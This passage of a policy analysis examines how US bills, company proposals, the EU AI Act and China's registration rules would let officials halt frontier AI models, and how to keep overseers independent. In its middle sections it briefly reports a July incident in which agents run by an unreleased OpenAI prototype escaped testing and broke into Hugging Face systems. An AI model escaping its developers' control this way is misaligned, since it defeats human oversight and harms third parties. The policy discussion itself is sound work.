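The June export control kept two of Anthropic's models offline for 19 days, on evidence that officials described to the company only verbally. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same Secretary of Commerce could still have halted the models for 19 days, but Anthropic would have received a document describing the dangerous circumstances, the conditions for lifting the order and any fix that would satisfy the government. The order could also have allowed the models to run once Anthropic added a specified safeguard.

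Anthropic's main defence, that other firms' models could find the same flaws in code, might not have helped it under the bill. The exception for publicly accessible information applies only when the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic could still have argued that fixing flaws in a particular body of code fell far short of a $1 billion catastrophe.

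It could have made that argument to a hearing officer, who would have had up to 30 days to decide. No judge would have heard it before the suspension ended.

To keep officials from falling back on older laws, the bill would be the only lawful route by which any federal officer, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other attempt to restrict a model on that ground would be unenforceable, and the lab could sue. The clause is strong, but whether it applies depends on the ground that officials give. The June order cited national security and no specific concern. A future official could cite Chinese access to American technology, use an export control again, and argue that the clause didn't apply.

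Anthropic's draft would probably have prevented the suspension in the form it took, since a judge would have wanted to see the evidence. OpenAI's blueprint would have changed nothing, because it adds no power to stop a model and leaves export law as it is. The NSA review in the American AI Security Act takes place before release, but the jailbreak was discovered after release, and US government testers had already examined the model's safeguards without finding it.

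The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the two models. It applies to a system that earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and the models had been on sale for only a few days. Coverage depends largely on whether "system" means one model or the whole Claude product line. If it means one model, the bill would exempt every new model when the least is known about it.

### Would they have reached the July incident?

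The July incident is a harder case, because the model that did most of the hacking was an unreleased prototype under evaluation. The Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, would not have covered it, for two reasons. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies only to systems offered to third parties, and that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The testing exception has a purpose, because safety tests are supposed to provoke bad behaviour and labs might run fewer of them if each one risked a shutdown. A better exception would end when the model gets out of the test.

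OpenAI's mandatory tests and the NSA's reviews apply only when a developer plans to release a model, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would probably have had little legal basis to intervene. OpenAI's blueprint includes periodic assessments of powerful models in internal use, but the assessors could only report their findings.

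That leaves the FRONTIER Act and perhaps Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers development and internal use. It also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, with no exception for testing, so it would have required OpenAI to tell the government that its agents had escaped.

A stop order would have been much harder to justify. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff knew that something had taken over an internal software store. Few officials would have concluded from this that a billion-dollar disaster was imminent, and the damage at Hugging Face did turn out to be small. OpenAI needed someone who could tell it to leave the tests off for a few more days until it understood what had happened. None of the American designs lets officials order such a short delay on a standard they could have met, so they could only have asked for one informally.

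### When is a halt worth its cost?

A halt is worthwhile if the probability of harm, times the loss that the halt would prevent, is greater than the cost of delay. In symbols, with *p* for the probability, *L* for the loss and *C* for the cost:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous model would do $20 billion of damage, a halt would prevent all of it, and each day of the halt costs $30 million in lost sales and benefits to users. A 45-day halt costs 45 × $30 million = $1.35 billion, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1.35 / 20, or about 6.8%.

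Now add a reviewer who decides on day 10 and is always right. If the alarm was false, the halt ends then and has cost only $0.3 billion. If the danger is real, the halt runs its full course. In billions of dollars, the condition becomes:

20*p* > 1.35*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above 0.3 / 18.95, or about 1.6%. A fast appeal therefore lets officials act on much weaker evidence, because their mistakes do less harm. Here an appeal makes early halts easier to defend, although people often think of it as protecting the lab at the expense of safety.

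This result depends heavily on how quickly the appeal is heard. If a hearing takes 30 days, as the FRONTIER Act allows, a false alarm costs $0.9 billion and the break-even chance rises to about 4.6%, which isn't much better than with no appeal.

The table shows the expected gain or loss from ordering a halt, in billions of dollars. Because reviewers also make mistakes, the last column assumes that the reviewer wrongly lifts one in ten justified halts.

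| Chance that the danger is real | No appeal | Day-10 appeal, always right | Day-10 appeal, wrongly lifts 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.15 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| 5% | −0.35 | +0.65 | +0.55 |
| 50% | +8.65 | +9.18 | +8.23 |

If there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, even the imperfect appeal makes a halt worthwhile when it would otherwise do more harm than good. At 50%, the appeal itself does more harm than good, because letting a real danger through is far worse than a few weeks of delay. Reviewers should therefore be slower to lift an order when the evidence of danger is strong. The FRONTIER Act handles this reasonably well by keeping an order in force while a court considers it.

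The same arithmetic supports a lower standard for smaller orders. Suppose holding one test for a week costs $5 million and might prevent $100 million of damage. The hold is worthwhile if the chance of preventing that damage is above 5%, even though the damage is only a tenth of the $1 billion threshold. Congress could let officials pause one test for a few days on reasonable suspicion, and keep the catastrophic standard for shutting down a product that millions of people use.

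No official will know these numbers precisely. Experts' estimates of the chance that a model is dangerous differ by a factor of ten or more, and dollars are a poor measure of lives. The calculation also leaves out the person making the decision, who might take most of the blame for a disaster and hardly any for a needless delay.

### Free speech, due process and takings

The US Constitution limits how Congress can regulate frontier models, and no Supreme Court decision settles how those limits apply to them. The most serious question is free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards.

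Opponents of licensing can point to the encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government treated publication as an export that needed a licence. A federal appeals court panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, though the court later withdrew that opinion. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A lab that publishes a model's weights could claim the same protection, and its users could claim a right to receive the model's output.

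Defenders of a stop power reply that weights are a list of numbers in which no human can read ideas, and that the government wants to control them for what they do when run, much as it controls a machine tool. Courts treat a law more leniently when it isn't aimed at a message. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States, although 170 million Americans used it to communicate.

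The reply is strongest for internal use and for agents that attack computers, because both look like conduct, and weakest for a ban on publishing weights. Officials' motives also matter. An order that punished a lab for its chatbot's political answers would be in serious legal trouble even if the statute allowed it.

If courts treat a release as speech, the speed of review becomes a constitutional matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court quickly and carry the burden of proof there. Anthropic's draft fits that rule fairly well. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review fit it badly, as would NSA reviews of up to 60 days if no judge were involved.

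The FRONTIER Act's exception for constitutional claims may be too narrow to help a lab that believes the Secretary has used a valid law to retaliate against it, as Anthropic successfully argued about the Pentagon in California. The exception covers claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A lab alleging retaliation might therefore have to wait for a final order.

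Due process is a smaller obstacle. The government normally has to give a company notice and a hearing before it takes away something valuable, but it can act first in an emergency. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a federal power to halt a mine at once if it endangered the public, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Supporters can say that a provisional order works the same way. A lab would answer that a "foreseeable and material" risk from a model is often a matter of opinion, unlike a collapsing slope, which an inspector can see. It would also object that the hearing officer works for the person who issued the order. That objection would probably fail without evidence of actual bias, because courts usually allow an agency both to bring a case and to decide it.

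The government must also pay compensation if it takes private property for public use. Labs could argue that a frontier model loses its value within months, so even a temporary halt may destroy much of that value. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking, and that courts should weigh the economic harm against other factors. A lab would therefore find it hard to win compensation for a 45-day halt. It would have a better case against a final order that the Secretary renewed every 90 days for two years, particularly if the danger was doubtful.

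### Which state laws would survive

Congress also has to decide whether a federal law replaces state laws on the same subject (preemption). As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws.

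The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Design | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | As introduced, overrides state rules in three areas; the November outline would keep stricter ones | In committee; no revised text yet |
| Anthropic's draft | Overrides certain laws, such as California's | Shown to lawmakers by October |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Overrides state laws on the same frontier risks | Company proposal |
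| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | – | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| American AI Security Act | – | In two House committees |
| EU AI Act | The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models | In force |

Industry groups want one national standard because complying with many different ones is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and that most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general (131 new ones in 2025), only a few of which concern frontier labs, so it is of little use for judging what a lab would save if it no longer had to send California a safety report.

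Supporters of state laws worry about trading existing rules for federal ones that might turn out weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the FRONTIER Act's override never expires. If Congress failed to update the law for ten years, as often happens with technology laws, no state could fill the gap. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full authority if there is no strong federal law, so its support for an override depends on its own draft counting as strong.

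Presidents have less power over state AI laws than they sometimes claim. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the president can't "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute, but the administration can still sue, arguing that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Congress could override the states, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

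Trahan changed her position after the midterms. On 19 November she published an outline that would make the FRONTIER Act a minimum standard instead of an override, so more protective state laws would survive. Lieu also says he would reject a bill that stops states from exceeding federal standards. It isn't clear whether Obernolte, the act's Republican sponsor, will accept the change. It also isn't clear who would decide whether a state law is more protective if, for example, it required faster incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits.

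A federal minimum that states can exceed makes more sense for disclosure than for stop powers. A lab can send California a longer report than it sends Washington with little extra work. If several states could each halt a training run, the most cautious one would in effect decide for the whole country, and a lab that had satisfied the federal court might have to start again in another court. The three areas that the original bill closes to the states don't clearly include halt orders, so Congress would need to decide whether states can issue them, whichever version it chose.

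The American bills have little time left, because any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the deadline. If it isn't, its sponsors can reintroduce it in the new House, where he will be in the Democratic leadership, and could extend it to cover models that escape from a test.

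## Keeping the overseer independent of industry and of politicians

The value of a stop power depends on the judgement of the person who decides when to use it. A lab gains if that person reads the evidence leniently. A president might want a harsh reading for a company that has criticised him, or a lenient one for a company whose owner funded his campaign. The overseer therefore needs to be independent of both the labs and politicians.

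An overseer is independent of industry if the labs can't reward it for favourable findings or punish it for unfavourable ones. Without that protection, it may be captured, meaning it comes to serve the companies it oversees. It is independent of politicians if officials can't steer its findings or orders for reasons other than its legal purpose, though the legislature still sets its goals and judges still review its orders.

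Protecting the overseer from politicians can make it more dependent on industry, and vice versa. Suppose Congress worries that a president will cut the overseer's funding, so it makes the five largest labs fund it equally. The president loses some influence, but each lab now supplies a fifth of the budget. Or suppose Congress worries about capture by industry, so it lets the White House replace any examiner who seems too friendly with the labs. A president could then replace any examiner by claiming that they were too friendly.

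The US testing centre, CAISSI, ran into this problem in April 2026, when it was still called CAISI. Its new director, Collin Burns, left within a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The removal could be defended as a guard against capture, since he would have been testing his former employer's models, but it could equally have been part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, as the two were in court at the time. A rule written in advance, such as one keeping every new official away from a former employer's models for two years, would have avoided the doubt.

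### How capture works

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want because they care about it more than anyone else does. If a weaker rule saves a lab $1 billion and costs the American public $2 billion, the public loses about $6 per person. Hardly anyone will write to Congress over $6, while the lab can spend millions on lawyers and lobbyists.

Industry can capture an overseer without bribery, because few people understand frontier models well enough to examine them, and many of those have worked at a lab or have friends who work at one. An examiner who learned the job at a lab may assume its habits are normal practice. Hiring only outsiders would avoid this, but they might not know which questions to ask.

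Examiners also rely on the lab's own data. The lab can answer a friendly examiner within the hour and make a hostile one wait for weeks without breaking a rule, which gives examiners a reason to stay on good terms with it.

A lab can pay several times a government salary, so an examiner who hopes to work there later may avoid upsetting its managers. The same hope can also make an examiner more thorough, because a lab may prefer to hire examiners who have shown that they can find serious problems.

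Companies may also help to write the rules that bind them. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI offered a full federal framework while Washington was still searching for one, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Legislators can check a public proposal for self-serving clauses, but they can't check private talks in the same way. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House in early August to end confusion over how frontier models are regulated. In such a meeting, a large lab could argue, without outsiders knowing, for tests that only large labs can afford.

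### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Under a system that Congress had authorised, Boeing's own employees reviewed designs on the agency's behalf. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

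The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Company employees who represented the FAA knew about this but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that FAA engineers hadn't fully understood MCAS when they certified the aircraft.

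The case is a strong warning against letting a lab's own staff inspect it on the government's behalf. They answer to a manager who wants to release the product, and an agency that leaves inspection to them gradually loses the knowledge it needs to check their work. The government would be more tempted to delegate inspection with AI, because it starts with fewer experts.

But the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation doesn't always fail. Congress kept the system after the crashes, but gave the FAA more say over who could represent the agency and made it illegal for Boeing's managers to interfere with those representatives. The case is also weak evidence about embedded evaluators such as METR's staff at Anthropic, because the lab doesn't employ them.

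### Silicon Valley Bank

On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and regulators closed it the next day. The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor. In April it published a review of its own conduct, which its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, had led.

Unlike the FAA, the Fed used its own examiners, and they found many problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Its assets had grown from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, and supervision hadn't kept up. According to the review, supervisors underestimated the bank's weaknesses and did too little to make it fix the ones they found.

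The review partly blamed a change of policy at the top. Congress relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, and the Fed's board relaxed them further. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required it. Barr was partly judging his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who disputes that his policies caused the failure.

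The bank's chief executive also sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, whose staff supervised the bank. Such directors take no part in supervision, and there is no good evidence that his seat protected the bank. An AI overseer should still avoid giving a lab's chief executive a similar seat.

The Fed had most of what people want for an AI overseer, including access to company records, power to give orders, its own income and governors with 14-year terms. Its examiners still did not act in time. New leaders could weaken supervision without dismissing anyone or giving a written order. An AI overseer could decline in the same way, and outsiders might not notice until after an accident.

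The comparison has limits, because the bank's main weakness was familiar. It had put short-term deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. An AI examiner would often have to act on dangers that experts still disagree about, so a demand for more evidence would be harder to meet and sometimes more reasonable.

### CAISSI since 2025

CAISSI has none of the Fed's protections. The table gives its main changes since the Trump administration reorganised it.

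| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns becomes director and leaves within a week; Chris Fall replaces him |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns; Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, NIST, becomes acting director |
| August 2026 | Congress starts asking why the centre has stopped publishing its safety reports |
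| October 2026 | News reports describe a plan to move three senior officials to the White House |
| November 2026 | Former officials say the centre's staff have been told to report informally to a White House office |

The reorganisation brought the centre closer to industry. Its official tasks included serving as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government, MeriTalk reported at the time. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, contrasts this with the old institute's mission, which involved working with universities and civil society. She concedes that those groups had struggled to be heard there too. A testing centre needs to talk to the companies it tests, but it can't easily represent them and examine them at the same time.

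The centre's $10 million budget, about an eighth of UK AISI's, also makes it rely more on what the labs report, because it can't afford its own tests. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the budget pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. At the same rate, twenty examiners at each of ten labs would cost $50 million a year.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable, though not all of this is evidence of interference. Fall resigned as director after three months, and the administration gave no reason. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cites a department official who said everyone had understood that the appointment was temporary, and reports that Raman was already assessing candidates for the permanent job. Four months later the centre still had no permanent director.

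The halt in publication is more worrying. The centre had published technical assessments of Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so the centre was still publishing around the start of the summer. Nobody has publicly explained the change, so outsiders can't tell whether officials wanted to keep dangerous details from attackers, to spare American companies embarrassment or to avoid contradicting the president.

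Reports about the White House's role rest on unnamed sources. Reuters relayed an account from the news site The Information, in which a senior Commerce official said that in about April Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three staff who move would report to them.

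Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and alter or mute findings to please the tech industry. If that happened, the industry would capture the centre through the politicians who control it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also objects to treating model safety as a national security matter. He argues that this gives officials a reason for secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

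Others think that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of security flaws across the government. NDTV noted that CAISI wasn't among the participants, which gives this view some support. Keeping the centre's findings free of politics may not protect anyone if nobody consults it.

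Influence with the president is valuable, but it lasts only as long as the president wants. By November there was no public sign of the extra money, and the centre hadn't resumed publishing. Representative Jay Obernolte wants to make the centre a permanent unit of NIST by law. That would make it more secure, but its officials would still answer to the Commerce Secretary.

### Public agencies and approved private evaluators

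Governments can do the examining themselves or use private firms. With private firms, the state can approve the evaluators, or each lab can choose its own. The table compares all three arrangements on the same questions.

| | Public agency | Private evaluator approved by the state | Auditor chosen by the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or the labs through a compulsory levy | Usually the lab | The lab |
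| Who can dismiss it? | The president or a minister | The lab, by switching to another; the state, by withdrawing approval | The lab |
| Who reads the findings? | Officials, and the public if the law requires it | The lab and usually the state | The lab's managers and board |
| Main weakness | Political control | Labs can look for the most lenient evaluator | The auditor may fear losing the contract |

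In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", the best-known plan for approved evaluators. The government sets a target, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain accident, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each lab must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The government checks the regulators and can withdraw their licences.

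Private regulators can pay competitive salaries and change their methods quickly, and a better method can win them customers. But the government still needs capable officials, because if it can't tell whether a model is safe, it will have trouble judging a regulator's methods. The small number of labs is also a problem, because a regulator with four clients loses a quarter of its income if one leaves.

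California legislators have proposed two bills on private auditing of AI. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certificate would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would encourage labs to seek examination, but also make them willing to pay a lot for an easy certificate. AB 1405 is narrower. It would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register and take reports of misconduct. Customers could find out who an auditor was and whether anyone had complained, but enrolment wouldn't show that the auditor was competent.

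The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire their own auditors, who often reported dirty plants as clean. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants. For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

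The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Measuring smoke is also far easier than judging a model, and a second evaluator rechecking an AI evaluation might honestly disagree with the first. But an AI law could copy the design cheaply. The labs would pay into a fund, and a public body would assign each lab an approved evaluator.

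Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, but they can't choose a more lenient rival, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI version could afford good staff. But there are so few frontier labs that the largest might dominate its board unless most directors came from outside the industry.

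### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, relies on auditors the labs choose. The National Law Review describes the accord's four layers.

1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
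3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls and monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers deal with them.

A board committee is a sensible structure for a company that wants to manage its own risks, because directors can overrule a manager who is in a hurry to release a model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

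The accord names no agency to check compliance, sets no penalties and doesn't require a company to publish its audits or send them to the government. It also doesn't specify what the board must do if an auditor finds a serious danger. ABC News reported in November that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies.

It also doesn't define what makes an auditor independent. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that two labs could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Her company sells this kind of assurance and would probably gain from stricter standards, but the criticism is correct.

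Financial auditing shows the risk of an overseer depending on the company it oversees. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, and collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. In 2002, Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of the company's board responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a public body to inspect auditors. The accord has a board committee but no ban on selling other services and no public inspectors.

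The text allows that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until then, a company could replace a critical auditor without outsiders necessarily finding out. Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn has asked what role government testing plays if the largest labs hire their own evaluators, according to ABC News. One answer is that a public agency could check the evaluators' work, as the inspectors did in Gujarat.

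### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for an AI agency

A public agency does not depend on a client, but its head may depend on the president. Congress used to limit this dependence by letting the president dismiss the leaders of some agencies only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld such a rule for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, and The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner* (2026) counts more than two dozen other agencies with similar protections.

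In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic FTC commissioners, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president, who must answer to the voters. He also argued that agencies free of the president may become more subservient to Congress.

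In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong". According to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the decision effectively ends the requirement that the FTC include members of both parties.

The Court counted making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them as executive powers. An AI agency that could order a lab to stop a model would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its leaders at will. The ruling makes little difference to the FRONTIER Act, which gives the Commerce Secretary the power to stop a model, because presidents could already dismiss cabinet members.

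Congress can't get around the ruling by giving oversight of AI labs to the Federal Reserve. The Court protected the Fed's governors in a separate case on the same day, *Trump v. Cook*. But Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that Congress may not assign the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

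The ruling on removals might not apply to a body that only tests models and reports its findings. Five justices agreed that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cited an older case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". According to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026), courts may therefore treat agencies with limited functions differently. No court has applied this distinction to AI testing, and a power to force labs to hand over models might already count as executive.

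The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies and reports to Congress, is a model for an independent overseer. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss them. Congress could create a similar office to test models and publish the results, and leave stop orders to an official who answers to the president. This would make it hard for a president to hide the findings, though a president could still ignore them.

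Agencies with executive powers could still have some protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a four-vote requirement would mean that at least one vote had to come from the other party.

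This kind of rule protects against bad orders much better than against inaction. The minority members could block a president who wanted to punish a lab by refusing to agree. But a president who wanted to shield a lab could dismiss both of them, leaving three members, who couldn't give an order on their own. Even without interference, finding a fourth vote could take days, which is too long in an emergency.

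### Which safeguards are worth having

Fixed terms can still help, even if a president can end them early, because a new president who wants to replace the head before the term ends has to do so openly and find someone the Senate will accept. But senators can only reject a nominee. They can't make the president nominate a better one, and an agency can run for months under an acting head, as CAISI has.

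Examiners, like their bosses, need protection from arbitrary or political dismissal. Federal employees have civil service rights against it, but the legal scholar Gillian Metzger notes, according to the ABA Journal, that the Court made no explicit exception for those rights. The Court may have made more dismissals possible, though other precedents still protect most staff. Members of the board that hears federal employees' appeals also had the kind of protection that FTC members have lost.

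A compulsory levy seems a better way to fund the overseer than yearly appropriations or fees that a lab negotiates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it oversees, and New York's law makes large AI developers pay a share of its new office's costs. If a statute sets the formula, a lab can't cut its payment in response to a finding it dislikes. Congress would need to guard against a White House that collects the levy and then refuses to spend it, and against a budget that depends too heavily on one company.

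Rotating examiners between labs makes friendships less likely to affect their judgement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. Rotation works less well for AI because there are few labs, examiners need months to learn how each one works, and an examiner who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI takes one lab's secrets to a rival. A team could replace a third of its members each year, so that somebody always remembers what the lab promised. Banning examiners for a year from joining a lab they have examined would address the risk that they go easy on it in the hope of a job, though it would also discourage some good applicants.

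Public reports are probably the most valuable safeguard, because they work against pressure from both industry and politicians. The law could require the overseer to publish a summary of every major evaluation within, say, 60 days, with any redactions marked and explained. An official who wanted to suppress a finding would have to break the law or persuade the examiners to change their report. The examiners could still soften their conclusions in advance, so the law should let those who disagree publish a dissent.

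Courts can protect a lab from a political order but can do much less about an overseer that is too lenient with every lab. A lab that receives a lenient report has no reason to sue, and members of the public often can't show the specific injury that federal courts require. A law could allow states or outside groups to sue when the overseer misses a deadline for testing or publishing. Judges could enforce the deadline even if they couldn't judge the quality of the test.

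That leaves Congress to deal with an overseer that tests on time but finds nothing. Committees can call examiners to testify, ask for unpublished reports and order an audit. They have more reason to do so when the president belongs to the other party, as he will from January 2027. But questions alone may achieve little. Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing, and three months later the centre still hadn't resumed.

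## China's example and the argument from competition

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is also an office of the ruling Communist Party, so nobody expects it to be independent of politicians. It repeatedly examines labs that are mostly private, which makes China a good test of the definition of continuing oversight. American critics of oversight usually have competition from China in mind when they warn against slowing American labs down.

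### How the Chinese state oversees its labs

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. The state has little need to own such companies because it has many other ways to influence them.

| Instrument | What officials do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Check public AI services before launch, and suspend them later if necessary | Political content |
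| Security review | Examine data handling, foreign share listings and equipment purchases | Foreign influence and control of data |
| Administrative guidance | Tell companies informally what the state wants | Whatever officials choose |
| Procurement | Decide which AI products state bodies may use | Security and support for Chinese suppliers |
| Allocation of computing power | Build data centres and steer chips towards favoured projects | Growth and self-reliance |

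China's registration rules took effect in August 2023. A company must assess a model's security and register it before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most chatbots. Officials can also make a company explain its training data and algorithms. They had approved 117 models by April 2024.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the security test.

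1. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. When people check a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable.
2. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them.
3. It writes another 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

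Officials then question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that many of their questions were about President Xi Jinping and other sensitive political subjects. An employee of one lab said its model failed at first, for reasons that weren't very clear, and took months to pass.

Eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of "core socialist values", including damage to the country's image and calls to overthrow the state. Most of the others concern discrimination, business secrets and personal rights. The list doesn't include help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A government-backed framework published in September 2025 discusses both dangers but isn't binding. The registration rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so the rules probably wouldn't have covered an internal prototype like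 the one that broke into Hugging Face.

Administrative guidance is harder to trace because officials often don't publish it. In 2025, Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying certain Nvidia chips, hoping to build up domestic suppliers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If guidance is partly why, the state is deciding which hardware private labs train on without owning a share in them.

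### Is China's system the middle path?

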